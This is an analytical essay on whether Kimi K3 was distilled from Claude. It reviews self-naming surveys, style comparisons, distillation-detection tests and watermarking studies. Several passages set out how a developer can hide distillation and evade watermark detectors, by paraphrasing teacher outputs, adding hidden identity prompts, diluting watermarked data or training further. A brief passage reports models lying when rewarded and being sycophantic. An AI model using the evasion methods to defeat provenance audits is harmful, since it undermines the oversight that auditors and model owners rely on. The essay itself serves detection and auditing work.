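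A model that learns to call itself Claude doesn't pick up much else from Claude either. After the same training, a large Qwen model called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, but it still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about Taiwan, while Sonnet 4 hedged every time in five answers. The experimenters ran each training set-up only once, so small differences between models may be noise, but the jump from 2.8% to 52.8% is far too large to be noise.

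### How often models misname themselves

How much K3's answers reveal depends on how many other models do the same. The March survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, tested 102 models with 56 requests each and no instructions about identity. In the results, 38 models identified themselves as a different model at least once (the introduction gives 36). DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its answers and Kimi K2.5 in 39%.

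Claude was among the 38. Asked in Chinese which company had developed it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered DeepSeek. Asked another question in Chinese, it said it was ChatGPT. Contamination is a much more likely cause than distillation, since much of the AI-generated Chinese text on the web comes from DeepSeek, though some of Moonshot's defenders have taken the answers as proof that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek. Anyone who accepts contamination as the explanation for Claude has to consider it for K3 too.

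Other surveys give different rates, mainly because they asked different questions and different numbers of them. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from another developer. The models that claimed Anthropic came from the Allen Institute, ByteDance, Mistral and Prime Intellect. The largest survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, from August, covered 190 models, and about 60% of them misnamed themselves at least once. That sounds worse than it is, because the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. Each model answered 320 short questions, in eight languages, and a model that misnames itself 0.3% of the time has a chance of

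1 − 0.997³²⁰ ≈ 62%

of doing it at least once in 320 answers.

A symptom that is common among independently trained models is weak evidence of extraction. Suppose that 37% of these models misname themselves at some point, as in the March survey, and that every model trained on extracted outputs does. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.37, or about 2.7, and it can't be higher because the rate among models trained on extracted outputs is already 100%. Seeing a model misname itself would therefore raise a 10% probability of extraction to only 23%.

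The 102 models may not all be independent. If 30 of them learned from extracted outputs and all 30 misnamed themselves, then only 8 of the other 72 (11%) did, and the ratio rises to 9. Nobody knows how many of the 102 learned from extracted outputs, so the survey can't establish the misnaming rate among independent models, which the calculation requires.

A screenshot of K3 claiming to be Claude is weaker evidence than a survey. If users held a million conversations with K3 in its first days, and K3 claimed to be Claude in one of every 10,000 (both numbers are invented), 100 conversations could have supplied the screenshot. One would then have appeared whether or not Moonshot had extracted anything. A user can also get the same screenshot by first telling the model that it is Claude, since most models will play along.

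How often a model gives a wrong name, and which name it gives, is more informative. In the July fine-tuning experiment, OLMo called itself GPT in 45.5% of answers after training on human text and in 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's. A single "GPT" answer is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely after training on GPT-4o's text, because models often call themselves ChatGPT anyway. OLMo called itself Claude in 2.8% of answers after training on human text and in 52.8% after training on Claude's, a ratio of about 19. These figures come from one model that had never been taught a name, and they would be different for a finished product. The comparison with human text can help show whether a model learned from Claude's text, but not how its developer got that text.

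Kimi's record looks more suspicious on this measure. When Kimi K2, its September 2025 update and K2.5 gave a wrong name in the August survey, that name was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but those names covered more than a dozen identities, which looks more like a model that nobody had taught any name. Text from Claude almost certainly shaped the earlier Kimi models somehow.

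Reasoning models from the large American companies identify themselves more reliably. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials. Two models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were more easily confused into identifying as Claude than as each other. K3 is also a reasoning model, so frequent confusion about its identity would be more unusual than surveys of all kinds of models suggest.

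### Greenblatt's tests of K3

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published a statistical analysis of K3's answers within days of the model's release. K3 identified itself as Claude in 7 of 48 answers, or about 15%, which The Insider described on 22 July as a significant share. Greenblatt also tested a Qwen model and a GPT model as controls, and neither called itself Claude in 48 answers.

If K3 and one of the controls were equally prone to the mistake, all seven cases would come from K3 only about 0.6% of the time. So the difference is probably real, but the calculation wrongly treats the 48 answers as independent. Most of the Claude claims came from a single wording of the question. Suppose Greenblatt had used six wordings eight times each, and six of the seven claims came from one of them (again, these numbers are invented). K3's rate would be 75% on that wording and 2.5% on the others,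 and the overall 15% would mostly reflect how often he used that wording.

Two controls are also too few to show that the Claude claims are rare. In the March survey, 64 of 102 models never misnamed themselves, so about 39% of random pairs would include no model that misnamed itself. Greenblatt's controls do show that the claims aren't universal among recent models, as some people had suggested they were. A DeepSeek model did call itself Claude, but that doesn't settle much either, because Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of extraction as well.

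Greenblatt also found that when he wrote the opening words of K3's answer and let K3 continue, it gave Claude model identifiers as its own. Every version of Claude has an identifier that programs send to Anthropic's API to select it, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which ends in a date. Real Claude models don't give these identifiers when asked about themselves. Users report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, calls itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

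K3 therefore can't have learned the identifiers from what Claude says about itself in conversation. They do appear next to Claude's text in API records, because Anthropic's system attaches one to each reply. If a company stored millions of these records, cleaned them carelessly and trained a model on them, the model could learn to connect the identifiers with its own answers. Learning Claude's style alone would be unlikely to produce this, because the student models in the fine-tuning experiment mostly named older and better-known models than their actual teachers.

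K3 could also have learned the identifiers innocently. Programmers type them into their code, much of which is public, and K3's pre-training data reportedly runs into early 2026. But public code is also full of OpenAI's identifiers, and K3 reportedly gave dated identifiers only for Claude. Datasets of Claude's reasoning also circulate openly on Hugging Face, often without a clear source. If Moonshot downloaded one that still had its labels, K3 could have learned the identifiers without Moonshot sending Claude any requests.

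Suppose that 20% of models trained on extracted API records would produce the identifiers, and 1% of all other models would. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so someone who began with odds of 1 to 9 that a model was trained on such records would move to 20 to 9, or 69%. Both percentages are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the 1%. If it were 5%, the ratio would fall to 4 and the probability to 31%. Measuring that rate would require giving the same opening words to many models with no suspected connection to Claude. Even then, the identifiers would do little to show whether a company extracted the labelled records itself or bought or downloaded them, because they would be about equally likely in either case.

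The identifier people usually quote from Greenblatt's results belongs to Opus 4.5 and includes a November 2025 date. It fits Anthropic's statement that the campaigns it found mostly targeted Opus models, but it does not support the White House's claim about Fable.

### Telling K3 that it is Claude

On 17 July, the day after K3's release, another group of researchers asked K3 ten times who it was, without any prior instructions. It said Kimi six times and Claude four times. None of the other six models in their test gave a wrong name. This is weak evidence of a rate much higher than Greenblatt's 15%, because four in ten is compatible with any true rate from about 17% to 69%, and the wording was different.

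A model trained on a great deal of Claude's text might learn Claude as a separate character, with its own behaviour, that the right instruction would bring out. To test whether K3 had learned such a character or only the name, the researchers added one line telling K3 that it was Claude and compared its behaviour with and without the line.

Zhipu's GLM 5.2 normally gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on topics that are sensitive in China, but to 85% when told it was Claude. In invented situations where it would be rewarded for lying, for example by claiming to have read a document that didn't exist, it lied 63% to 69% of the time with no instruction and 22% of the time when told it was Claude. Most of this drop in lying was not specific to Claude, because telling GLM that it was ChatGPT or just a helpful assistant also lowered the rate to between 20% and 40%.

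K3 lied in 1% of trials both with and without the instruction. But the real Claude hardly ever lied in this test either, so acting more like Claude would barely have changed K3's rate. The result therefore can't distinguish a model with no trace of Claude's character from one that behaves like Claude all the time. The censorship questions didn't help, because Moonshot's servers blocked most of them before they reached K3. Oddly, K3 accepted the name Claude in only five of ten trials, although it had called itself Claude unprompted three days before Moonshot's apparent correction. Most models accept almost any name, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that it was Kimi in all ten trials.

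The researchers thought any Claude material in K3's training had merged into its single default character. If so, K3 should sound at least somewhat like Claude without being told to.

### Similarity of writing and reasoning

Models have recognisable habits even in very short outputs. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) identified the right model out of 51 for 701 of 756 answers, each only a sequence of whole numbers. Working out where a model got its habits is harder than recognising them. The identity-swap researchers tried to do this using a few phrases Claude often uses. For example, Claude often begins an honest but unwelcome answer with words like "I want to be direct with you". The table gives the percentage of answers to the lying scenarios that contained each feature.

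| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | K3 | K3 told it is Claude | GLM 5.2 | GLM 5.2 told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty phrase with "with you" | 88 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 42 |
| "genuinely" | 92 | 37 | 56 | 48 | 28 | 69 |
| "I appreciate" | 1 | 0 | 21 | 23 | 11 | 61 |
| Em dash | 0 | 92 | 95 | 92 | 54 | 93 |

K3 used the honesty phrase about an eighth as often as Sonnet, whether or not it was told that it was Claude. Its punctuation was almost the same as GPT-5.2's. When GLM was told that it was Claude, its use of the honesty phrase moved closer to Claude's, but it also began saying "I appreciate" and using em dashes far more than Sonnet did. It seems to have learned an exaggerated version of Claude's style, probably in part from what people write about Claude online.

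These figures are evidence against the version of the accusation in which K3 is basically Claude under another name, but they are much weaker evidence against extraction in general. Moonshot may have wanted Claude's programming sessions, which contain few delicate conversations about honesty. If it used Claude to grade K3's work or write problems, little or none of Claude's prose would have entered the training data. Long reinforcement learning after the imitation stage can also gradually remove phrases learned from a teacher. The researchers also picked the phrases by hand and compared K3 with a Sonnet model, not an Opus one.

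A resemblance would have been hard to interpret, because American models are also growing alike. One user who sets models unusual programming tasks noticed that both Claude and ChatGPT use the word "verdant" whenever a task involves green. In the identity-swap study, K3 matched Sonnet on seven of eight personality measures, and GLM matched Sonnet almost as well, so the most likely explanation is that companies train their assistants to have a similar polite and careful manner. Zvi noted in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* that K3 scored almost at Claude's level on a test of sycophancy, meaning a tendency to flatter or agree with the user, and wondered how much of that came from distillation. The sycophancy may have come from distillation, but developers who reward answers that people like tend to get sycophantic models even without it.

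Reasoning style should be better evidence than chat style, since a developer has less reason to polish text that customers seldom read. Greenblatt found that K3 talked about its values much as Claude does, but that its reasoning traces looked more like those of OpenAI's models. In August, researchers found K3's reasoning unusually compatible with that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", as The Indian Express reported. If K3 resembles Claude in some ways and OpenAI's models in others, Moonshot may have used several teacher models, or K3 may have picked up habits common to recent reasoning models. Formal statistical tests with stated error rates can provide somewhat better evidence than a list of phrases.

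### How a developer can remove the traces

K3 stopped calling itself Claude almost immediately. When the identity-swap researchers tested it again on 20 July, K3 said it was Kimi in all ten answers to the direct question, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 answers across four of their test conditions. If K3 had still been claiming to be Claude 15% of the time, the chance of seeing no such claim in 40 answers would have been about 0.15%. The researchers suspected that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

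A company can easily correct a model that gives the wrong name for itself. It can add a hidden instruction with the right name to every conversation, a practice common enough that the March survey had to leave out 25 models because of it. It can also fine-tune the model on a few hundred conversations in which the model names its developer correctly. Neither step is a sign of extraction, because any company would want its product to know its own name, whether the wrong one came from extraction or from the web.

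Style is harder to remove, but not very hard. A developer can have another model rewrite the teacher's answers before training on them, and the caveman experiment suggests that even crude rewriting removes most of the effect on the name the student gives itself. A correct proof or program doesn't depend on the teacher's wording, so the skill in a worked solution could survive rewriting quite well. The student could then learn from its teacher without sounding like it.

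Developers also often train models specifically not to call themselves ChatGPT, because so many used to. Greenblatt found that when K3's reasoning mentioned a creator it should avoid claiming, it named OpenAI about three times as often as Anthropic. K3's answers may therefore have pointed to Claude partly because Moonshot had worked harder on removing ChatGPT, and the lack of ChatGPT claims is not evidence that Moonshot didn't extract from OpenAI's models.

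Investigators have responded with indirect prompts. *STEMMA* (2026) uses them to look for inconsistencies, on the view that models already answer direct questions about their identity well enough. Developers can train against indirect prompts too once they know about them. If K3 showed no inconsistencies now, that would be weak evidence of independence, because a company that had extracted Claude's outputs would have had a strong reason to remove them. Evidence in older models is harder to remove. K2.5's weights have been public since early 2026, and Moonshot can't change the copies others have already downloaded.

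## Statistical tests of whether one model was trained on another

K3 would resemble Claude to some degree even if Moonshot had never sent Claude a request. Resemblance between them therefore means little until someone measures how much resemblance independent training produces.

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, scored how close small student models' answers were in meaning to their teachers', with higher scores for closer answers. Fine-tuning on the teachers' answers raised a Qwen student's score from 0.788 to 0.862 and a Llama student's from 0.814 to 0.874. Someone who saw only the Llama student's starting score could mistake it for a sign of copying. Each student came from the same family as its teacher, so the starting scores are probably higher than they would be for models from unrelated companies.

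### The null hypothesis and the p-value

A formal test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the developer trained the suspect model without the teacher's text. The tester then picks a statistic, a number that should be higher if the suspect did learn from the teacher. A natural choice is the average log probability the suspect assigns to each token of the teacher's text, which measures how well it predicts that text. Imitation training raises this number on the training text, so a student should assign higher probability to its teacher's wording than a model not trained on that teacher would.

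To find out what an innocent model would score, the tester trains n comparison models without the teacher's text and scores them in the same way. If k of them score at least as high as the suspect, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

The extra 1s count the suspect itself. If the suspect is just one more independent model, it is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 models, so it comes first with probability 1/(n + 1). With 49 comparison models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/50, or 0.02, however extreme the suspect's score. A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 comparison models.

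A p-value of 0.02 means that an independent model would rank this high 2% of the time. It is not the chance that the developer is innocent, which also depends on how likely distillation seemed before the test.

The formula also assumes that a suspect model that wasn't trained on the other model would be a typical member of the comparison group. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory but very hard for K3.

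### Comparison models

Chen and Du's *Poster* (2026), a three-page conference paper from October, applies this test to small models. Chen and Du had a teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B, write out its reasoning on 500 questions. They fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama-3.2-3B on that reasoning and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions, using a random half of the questions for each copy. Since both groups started from the same model and went through the same training procedure, the effects of Llama's earlier training should cancel out when the groups are compared.

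For each question, Chen and Du calculated how much better the suspect's score fitted the distilled group than the independent group, then added up the results over all 500 questions. The method's accuracy comes almost entirely from this adding up. On a single question, it caught fewer than 10% of distilled models at a 5% false-positive rate, but over 500 questions the two groups' totals did not overlap.

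The reported accuracy on single questions implies that the groups' averages were only about 0.63 standard deviations apart, if the scores follow bell curves. If the questions were also independent of one another, the gap in the total would be

0.63 × √500 ≈ 14 standard deviations

Real questions overlap, so the true gap is smaller, but the test has plenty to spare.

Chen and Du's test flagged every distilled model and none of the independent ones. They report the false-positive rate as 0.02 because 50 comparison models can't establish a lower rate. With only five comparison models, the lowest possible p-value would have been 0.167.

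The tester needs the teacher's reasoning and the suspect's token probabilities. A version that uses only the token the suspect would choose at each point did just as well in this experiment.

Paraphrasing the training data weakens the test. When Chen and Du had the teacher paraphrase its reasoning before training the suspects on it, the suspects' scores fell, and they fell further when another company's model did the paraphrasing. Some suspects' scores landed in the gap between the two comparison groups, but the test still flagged all of them at the 0.05 level, using 20 comparison models per group. The groups separated cleanly again when Chen and Du trained the distilled comparison models on paraphrased text too, but a real auditor would have to guess how the company had paraphrased its data.

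The test also needs questions that the suspect's developer used for training. Chen and Du assume that the teacher's owner can find them in its API logs. For K3, Anthropic would have to supply the exchanges that it attributes to Moonshot, so any mistakes in that attribution would carry over into the test. The test could then provide evidence of whether Moonshot trained on those exchanges, which account records usually don't show. If Moonshot had used them only for benchmarking, K3 should predict Claude's answers no better than an independent model does.

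A more serious weakness for K3 is that Chen and Du's independent models learned from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning. A model that had learned to reason step by step from any teacher might well predict Qwen's reasoning better than these models did. The fair comparison for K3 would be with models that had learned from Moonshot's own specialists or from an open model such as DeepSeek's. Without that comparison, the perfect separation in the experiment does not show that the test can distinguish one teacher's reasoning from another's.

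### Routing patterns in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model such as K3, some experts handle mostly code or mostly chemistry, and some pairs of experts tend to be active together. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Leave It to the Experts* that a student model inherits these patterns from its teacher.

They ran 280 prompts from several subjects through the models. For each subject, they recorded how often the router picked each expert and how often each pair of experts worked on the same token. They then measured the distance between the student's pattern and the teacher's. Because the numbering of experts is arbitrary, they used whichever renumbering brought the two patterns closest together.

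The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters. Li and colleagues treated its router as hidden, so they trained a 16-billion-parameter stand-in to imitate R1's answers and examined the stand-in's router instead. The students were versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMoE. For each of nine datasets, the researchers trained one student that was distilled from R1 and one that was not, and the method had to identify the distilled one.

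Li and colleagues report 94% accuracy, but that figure weights four subject areas equally, even though programming had four of the nine pairs and mathematics had one. Across all nine pairs, the method got eight right, or 89%. When they also used stand-ins for the students, it got all nine. Guessing by coin flip would do that once in 512 tries, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

It is less clear that the method was detecting routing habits. A classifier that used only the style of the answers correctly identified seven of the nine pairs. The method also did better with stand-ins for the students than with the students' real routers. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because both stand-ins then had the same architecture. But a student's stand-in learns only from the student's text, so any information its router contains about the teacher must already have been in that text. The result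 is good evidence that distilled students write like their teachers, but it only weakly supports the claim that they inherit routing habits.

The method always picks one model of each pair as the one that learned from the teacher, even if neither did, so it has no false-positive rate. It also requires a pair, and K3 has no counterpart that Moonshot trained without Claude. A tester could use the routing distance as the statistic in the p-value formula, but would then need a group of independent models, as Chen and Du did.

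The method failed only on a set of programming-contest problems, where the independent student's routing was slightly closer to R1's than the distilled student's. Li and colleagues think that models learn to give similar answers to coding problems whoever teaches them. That would make K3 harder to test, because programming is one of the skills that Moonshot allegedly wanted from American models. Li and colleagues also leave distillation through reinforcement learning to future work, so the method is untested on a student whose teacher only graded its answers.

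### Watermarks that a student inherits

A simple text watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to mark half of the vocabulary as favoured for the next token. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of the tokens in ordinary text are favoured, compared with 60% in watermarked text. In 1,000 tokens, ordinary text would contain about 500 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 16. Watermarked text would contain about 600, which is more than six standard deviations higher.

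A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a weaker bias toward the same favoured tokens. If it chooses them 50.5% of the time, when chance would give 50%, the excess in 1,000 tokens is 5, too few to distinguish from chance. In 100,000 tokens the excess is 500, or about three standard deviations. A tester therefore needs far more text to detect the watermark in a student than in the teacher.

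In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues introduced a test of this kind that counts favoured tokens in the suspect model's output. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues proposed a stronger test in *Watermark Basins* in October 2026. Sander also co-wrote the new paper, which makes it less likely that the older test was compared unfairly.

Counting works only where the same context recurs often. If the favoured tokens depend on one preceding token, the student's training data contains thousands of examples of what follows "the", so the student can learn which tokens are favoured there. If they depend on three, most combinations are too rare for the student to learn. Counting also works less well when the distiller samples the teacher at a low temperature. This setting makes the teacher choose its most likely tokens more often, so the watermark changes fewer of its choices.

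Chang and colleagues looked for the watermark in the model's parameters instead. They found that training on watermarked text moves a student in the direction that any training on the same task would, plus a small step in a direction specific to the key. Their detector estimates that small step from the suspect's text alone:

1. The tester collects the suspect's answers to about 1,900 questions and scores about a million tokens of them.
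2. The teacher's owner has its model answer other questions under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that it has never used in its product.
3. For each collection of text, the tester calculates how the parameters of a small reference model would have to change to make that text more likely.
4. Most of this change reflects the subject and the format, which every key shares. The tester removes the 100 directions in which the texts of 43 ordinary models vary most.
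5. The tester ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely the remaining change for each one matches the suspect's.

The p-value comes from the same formula as before, with decoy keys in place of comparison models. If the real key beats all 999 decoys, p is 1/1,000. Decoys are much easier to obtain than comparison models, since each takes about 27 minutes on one graphics processor and the tester can reuse them for the next suspect.

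Chang and colleagues started with 24 models, ranging from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters, and fine-tuned students from them on the mathematical reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their method detected 79% of 1,200 students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The 2024 method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

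Many of the students the method missed had barely learned the task. The smallest answered about 1% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, and the method rarely detected it. Among students based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruction model, it detected all of those trained with the one-token watermark and 92% of those with the three-token one. Chang and colleagues conclude that evading detection means giving up the skill, but students based on the base version of the same Qwen3 model are an exception. They learned the mathematics about as well, yet the method detected only 74% of them with the one-token watermark and 24% with the three-token one.

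The test weakens when watermarked examples are mixed with other training data. With the three-token watermark, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples were watermarked, and it detected more than 90% of student models only when that share reached about 75%. The test questions also have to match the subject of the training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method detected all of the student models trained on mathematics when the tester asked similar mathematics questions, but only 5% with programming questions and 1% in ordinary chat.

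Further training on unmarked text can also hide the watermark. The table gives the share of distilled students detected after such training, for the three-token watermark at a 1% false-positive rate. The last column uses Sander and colleagues' test for open-weight models, which measures how the student responds to the text it trained on.

| Further training | Detected from the student's text | Detected with access to the weights |
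|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on programming and science | 1% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics in eight languages | 4% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on school mathematics | 93% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 100% | 100% |

The reassuring results for reinforcement learning come from very small runs. In one of them, the parameters moved about a hundredth as far as they did during the fine-tuning on programming and science. Moonshot put K3 through far more reinforcement learning, so a watermark might not survive it.

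The guaranteed false-positive rate is an average over randomly drawn keys, but a company uses one key against every suspect. At a nominal rate of 5%, the typical key flagged 4.3% of clean models, and the worst of 1,000 keys flagged about a quarter. The worst key would seldom exceed 13.5% by chance alone. A company could address this by testing its key on a range of clean models before accusing anyone.

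### Bessent's watermarks

A watermark test works only if the teacher's text was already watermarked when the distiller collected it. Anthropic is adding watermarks to Claude models launched in the EU after 2 August 2026, wherever customers use them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Moonshot had already published K3's weights by that date, and Fable 5 is older than K3.

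ETV Bharat's *Anthropic To Watermark Text And Files Generated By Claude AI* (2026) reported in August that European law also requires Anthropic to watermark its older models after a transition period. The Free Press Journal found no confirmed timeline for this. K3 therefore can't have inherited the watermark Anthropic announced.

The "watermarks" that Treasury Secretary Bessent mentioned in July could have been Google's. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. A Chinese model trained on enough of that text might carry the pattern, and Google could look for it. An American company could also have been watermarking its text secretly, which would make sense if it wanted to catch distillers.

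Bessent named neither a teacher nor a method. The Straits Times reported that he added, "we're going to be looking at that in the coming days or weeks", which sounds more like the start of an inquiry than its result. Later news coverage does not appear to include a published test. His remark therefore adds almost nothing to the case that K3 learned from Fable. To make it useful, the government would have to say which teacher's key it tested, how much text it used, what p-value it got, and how many models it tried.

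Anthropic's new watermarks could help with later disputes. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed. Chang and colleagues tested SynthID on 50 student models per setting and detected all of them with the one-token version and 78% with the three-token version, at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermarks may not be detectable in short or narrowly factual text, which leaves the model little choice of words, but step-by-step mathematics evidently leaves enough choice for detection.

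Anthropic is opening a detector to regulators, law enforcement, independent researchers and others, according to its support page. The detector checks whether a text carries Claude's watermark. A student model's text carries a much fainter pattern, so running text from K3's successors through the detector a page at a time would probably find nothing, even if Moonshot had trained them on Claude. Chang and colleagues' test requires text that the teacher wrote under its secret key, so Anthropic would have to run the test itself or give an auditor the means to do so.

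Even a clear detection would not show how the text reached the developer. Anthropic says the watermark can't be traced to a particular person or organisation, so a detection could not distinguish an extraction campaign from the developer's download of an existing dataset. Watermarked text will also spread across the web, where developers will collect it along with other pages. Even a press release that a person wrote and Claude tidied up may carry the mark. If the dilution result also holds for large models, a small amount of such text should not produce a positive result.

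### What open weights add

K3's weights are public, so people outside Moonshot can read the token probabilities that Chen and Du's test uses and see which of the model's experts process each token.

Access to the student's weights would help most if the teacher had been watermarked. With the weights, Sander and colleagues' test could find a watermark that later fine-tuning had hidden from the text-based test. Their test used the exact text the students had trained on, but a provider with good logs could have much of that text.

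Independent researchers can score K3 on Claude answers they buy themselves. They can't easily run Chen and Du's full test, because Claude's reasoning is mostly hidden from customers and the suspected exchanges are in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic has both, and it has been able to download K3 since 27 July, so it is best placed to run the test. But because Anthropic is the accuser, its unsupported word would persuade Moonshot's defenders less than anyone else's. An outside auditor with the same material could publish a result that both sides would find harder to dismiss.

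### Many comparisons and contaminated models

Someone who runs enough tests will get a positive result sooner or later. If a tester checks 50 pairs of suspects and teachers at a threshold of 0.02 and no distillation took place in any of them, the expected number of false alarms is

50 × 0.02 = 1

At a significance level of 0.02, the chance of at least one false alarm in fifty independent tests is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The American agencies' September advisory names eighteen models that Moonshot supposedly distilled. If Moonshot had used none of them, testing K3 against each at the same level would still produce at least one false alarm about 30% of the time, again assuming independence.

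The usual remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 50 pairs, the threshold becomes 0.0004, and reaching it takes at least 2,499 comparison models or decoy keys. Testing that many decoy keys would take roughly 1,100 hours on one graphics processor, which is affordable, but training that many comparison models of K3's size is unrealistic. Testers should also say how many pairs they tried, since a positive result from the only pair tested is much stronger evidence than the best result from 50.

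Contamination is harder to correct for. A model trained on web data that contains a lot of Claude's text will predict such text unusually well, even without any extraction. Suppose K3 outscores all 49 models in a comparison group trained without Claude's text. Its p-value is 1/50, or 0.02. If the tester then trains a second group of 49 with a realistic amount of stray Claude text, and 10 of them score at least as high as K3, the p-value rises to 11/50, or 0.22, solely because the comparison group changed.

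The same problem reduces the likelihood ratio. With a detection rate of 1.0 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, a positive result is

1.0 / 0.02 = 50

times as likely if the developer distilled the teacher as if it did not. If contamination raises the false-positive rate to 0.2, the ratio falls to

1.0 / 0.2 = 5

Someone who began with odds of 1 to 9 would end up at a probability of 85% in the first case and 36% in the second. Detection was already perfect, so raising the detection rate could not make up the difference. Measuring the actual false-positive rate requires a more realistic comparison group, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Claude's text was in Moonshot's web data.

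Watermark tests are less prone to this problem because unmarked Claude text can't trigger them. So none of the Claude text that was on the web before August 2026 should trigger a test for Anthropic's new watermark.

### From small students to K3

The largest student in Chang and colleagues' main experiment had 8.2 billion parameters, and K3 has about 340 times as many. But size alone may not be the main obstacle to detection. The larger students were generally easier to detect than the smallest ones, probably because they learned more from the teacher, and a model of K3's size should learn very well.

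The training is a bigger difference. Chang and colleagues trained their students on 1,900 examples, all from one teacher and on one subject, and in most of the experiments they did no further training. Chen and Du trained theirs on about 250. K3 went through several more stages after its fine-tuning on worked examples. If some of those examples came from Claude, the final model may have learned part of what they taught indirectly, from Moonshot's specialists. Neither study included this kind of indirect learning.

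K3's sources were probably mixed as well. If a tenth of its worked examples came from Claude, a watermark test that behaved as it did on small student models would find nothing, even if Claude's text had been watermarked. The amount of watermarked text may matter more than its share, in which case a tenth of a very large dataset could be enough to detect. The dilution experiment can't settle this, because it kept the number of examples fixed at 1,900 and changed only the share.

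Comparison models of K3's size would be expensive but not impossible to make. By the earlier estimate, a thousand H100 chips could fine-tune K3 on 3.5 billion tokens in about two hours, so a hundred versions would take eight or nine days. The difficulty is finding a suitable model to start from. A tester who had the version of K3 from before post-training could fine-tune some copies on Claude's answers and others on an open model's answers, and any contamination from pre-training would be the same in both groups. Even then, the tester would have to guess the rest of Moonshot's training recipe, because Chen and Du's method assumes that the suspect and comparison models had the same training.

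A negative result on K3 would be weak evidence that it had no teacher, because dilution, rewording or later training could each have hidden the teacher's influence. A strong positive result would be stronger evidence, provided the comparison group included models that had learned from other teachers and from ordinary web data. None of the three methods would be likely to detect Moonshot's use of Claude if Claude had only graded K3's attempts or written problems.

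## Combining the evidence into a judgement

People usually argue about K3 as though Moonshot had either copied it or invented it. Those two options leave out the case in which Moonshot took a great many of Claude's outputs and got little from them. A sudden improvement has at least three possible explanations:

- A: the developer did no systematic extraction. It may still have trained on its own models' outputs, on open models' outputs, or on a rival's text that it picked up by accident.
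- B: the developer extracted a rival's outputs, and they made a minor contribution to the gain.
- C: the developer extracted a rival's outputs, and they supplied most of the gain.

The line between B and C falls at half of the gain because "most" needs a cutoff. A contribution of 45% is not minor, and outsiders have no measurement that could distinguish it from 55%.

Gavin Leech made a rare attempt to quantify the causes of K3's outsized benchmark gains, and Zvi reproduced his estimates in July. Leech guessed that 15% of the gains came from distillation from Claude, 25% from training aimed at the benchmarks, and 20% from cheating and exploiting flaws in the scoring. He attributed only 3 of the 15 percentage points for distillation to imitating Claude's text, and the other 12 to having frontier models grade Moonshot's own synthetic data or choose the best of several attempts. If he is right,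 four-fifths of Claude's contribution left little of Claude's wording in K3, and tests that look for that wording would mostly miss it. But these are one person's guesses, with no experiment to support them.

### Which evidence separates which explanations

| Evidence | Was there extraction? (A against B and C) | Did it supply most of the gain? (B against C) |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | Strong, if the attribution is right | Weak, unless the volume is tiny |
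| The model gives a rival's name | Weak to moderate | Almost none |
| Statistical tests of the model's text | Strong, with suitable comparison models | Weak |
| Dates of access and release | Weak | Strong for a particular teacher |
| Score compared with the trend | Weak | Moderate |
| Retraining without the outputs | None, since it presupposes extraction | Decisive |

Account records are little help in telling B from C because a company decides how much to collect before it knows how much the material will help. A very small count would be evidence against C, but the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot are enough for either. The name a model gives itself is no better for telling them apart, since a thousand of Claude's answers were enough to make one open model call itself Claude about half the time.

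Fable became available on 9 June, about five weeks before K3's release. It was then withdrawn, and returned on 1 July, about two weeks before the release. These dates make it unlikely that Fable supplied most of K3's gain, but they don't rule this out for older Claude models.

### A worked example

Suppose a company releases a surprisingly strong model. A rival's account records connect the company to large-scale querying, the model sometimes gives the rival's name as its own, and its score fits the company's earlier trend. The numbers below are invented. The first row gives the probability of each explanation before any evidence, and the next three give the probability of each piece of evidence if that explanation is true.

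| | A: no extraction | B: minor contribution | C: most of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Account records | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rival's name | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score on trend | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product of the column | 0.0018 | 0.12 | 0.016 |
| Final probability | 1% | 87% | 12% |

To get the final probabilities, divide each product by the sum of all three. For B, this is

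0.12 / (0.0018 + 0.12 + 0.016) ≈ 87%

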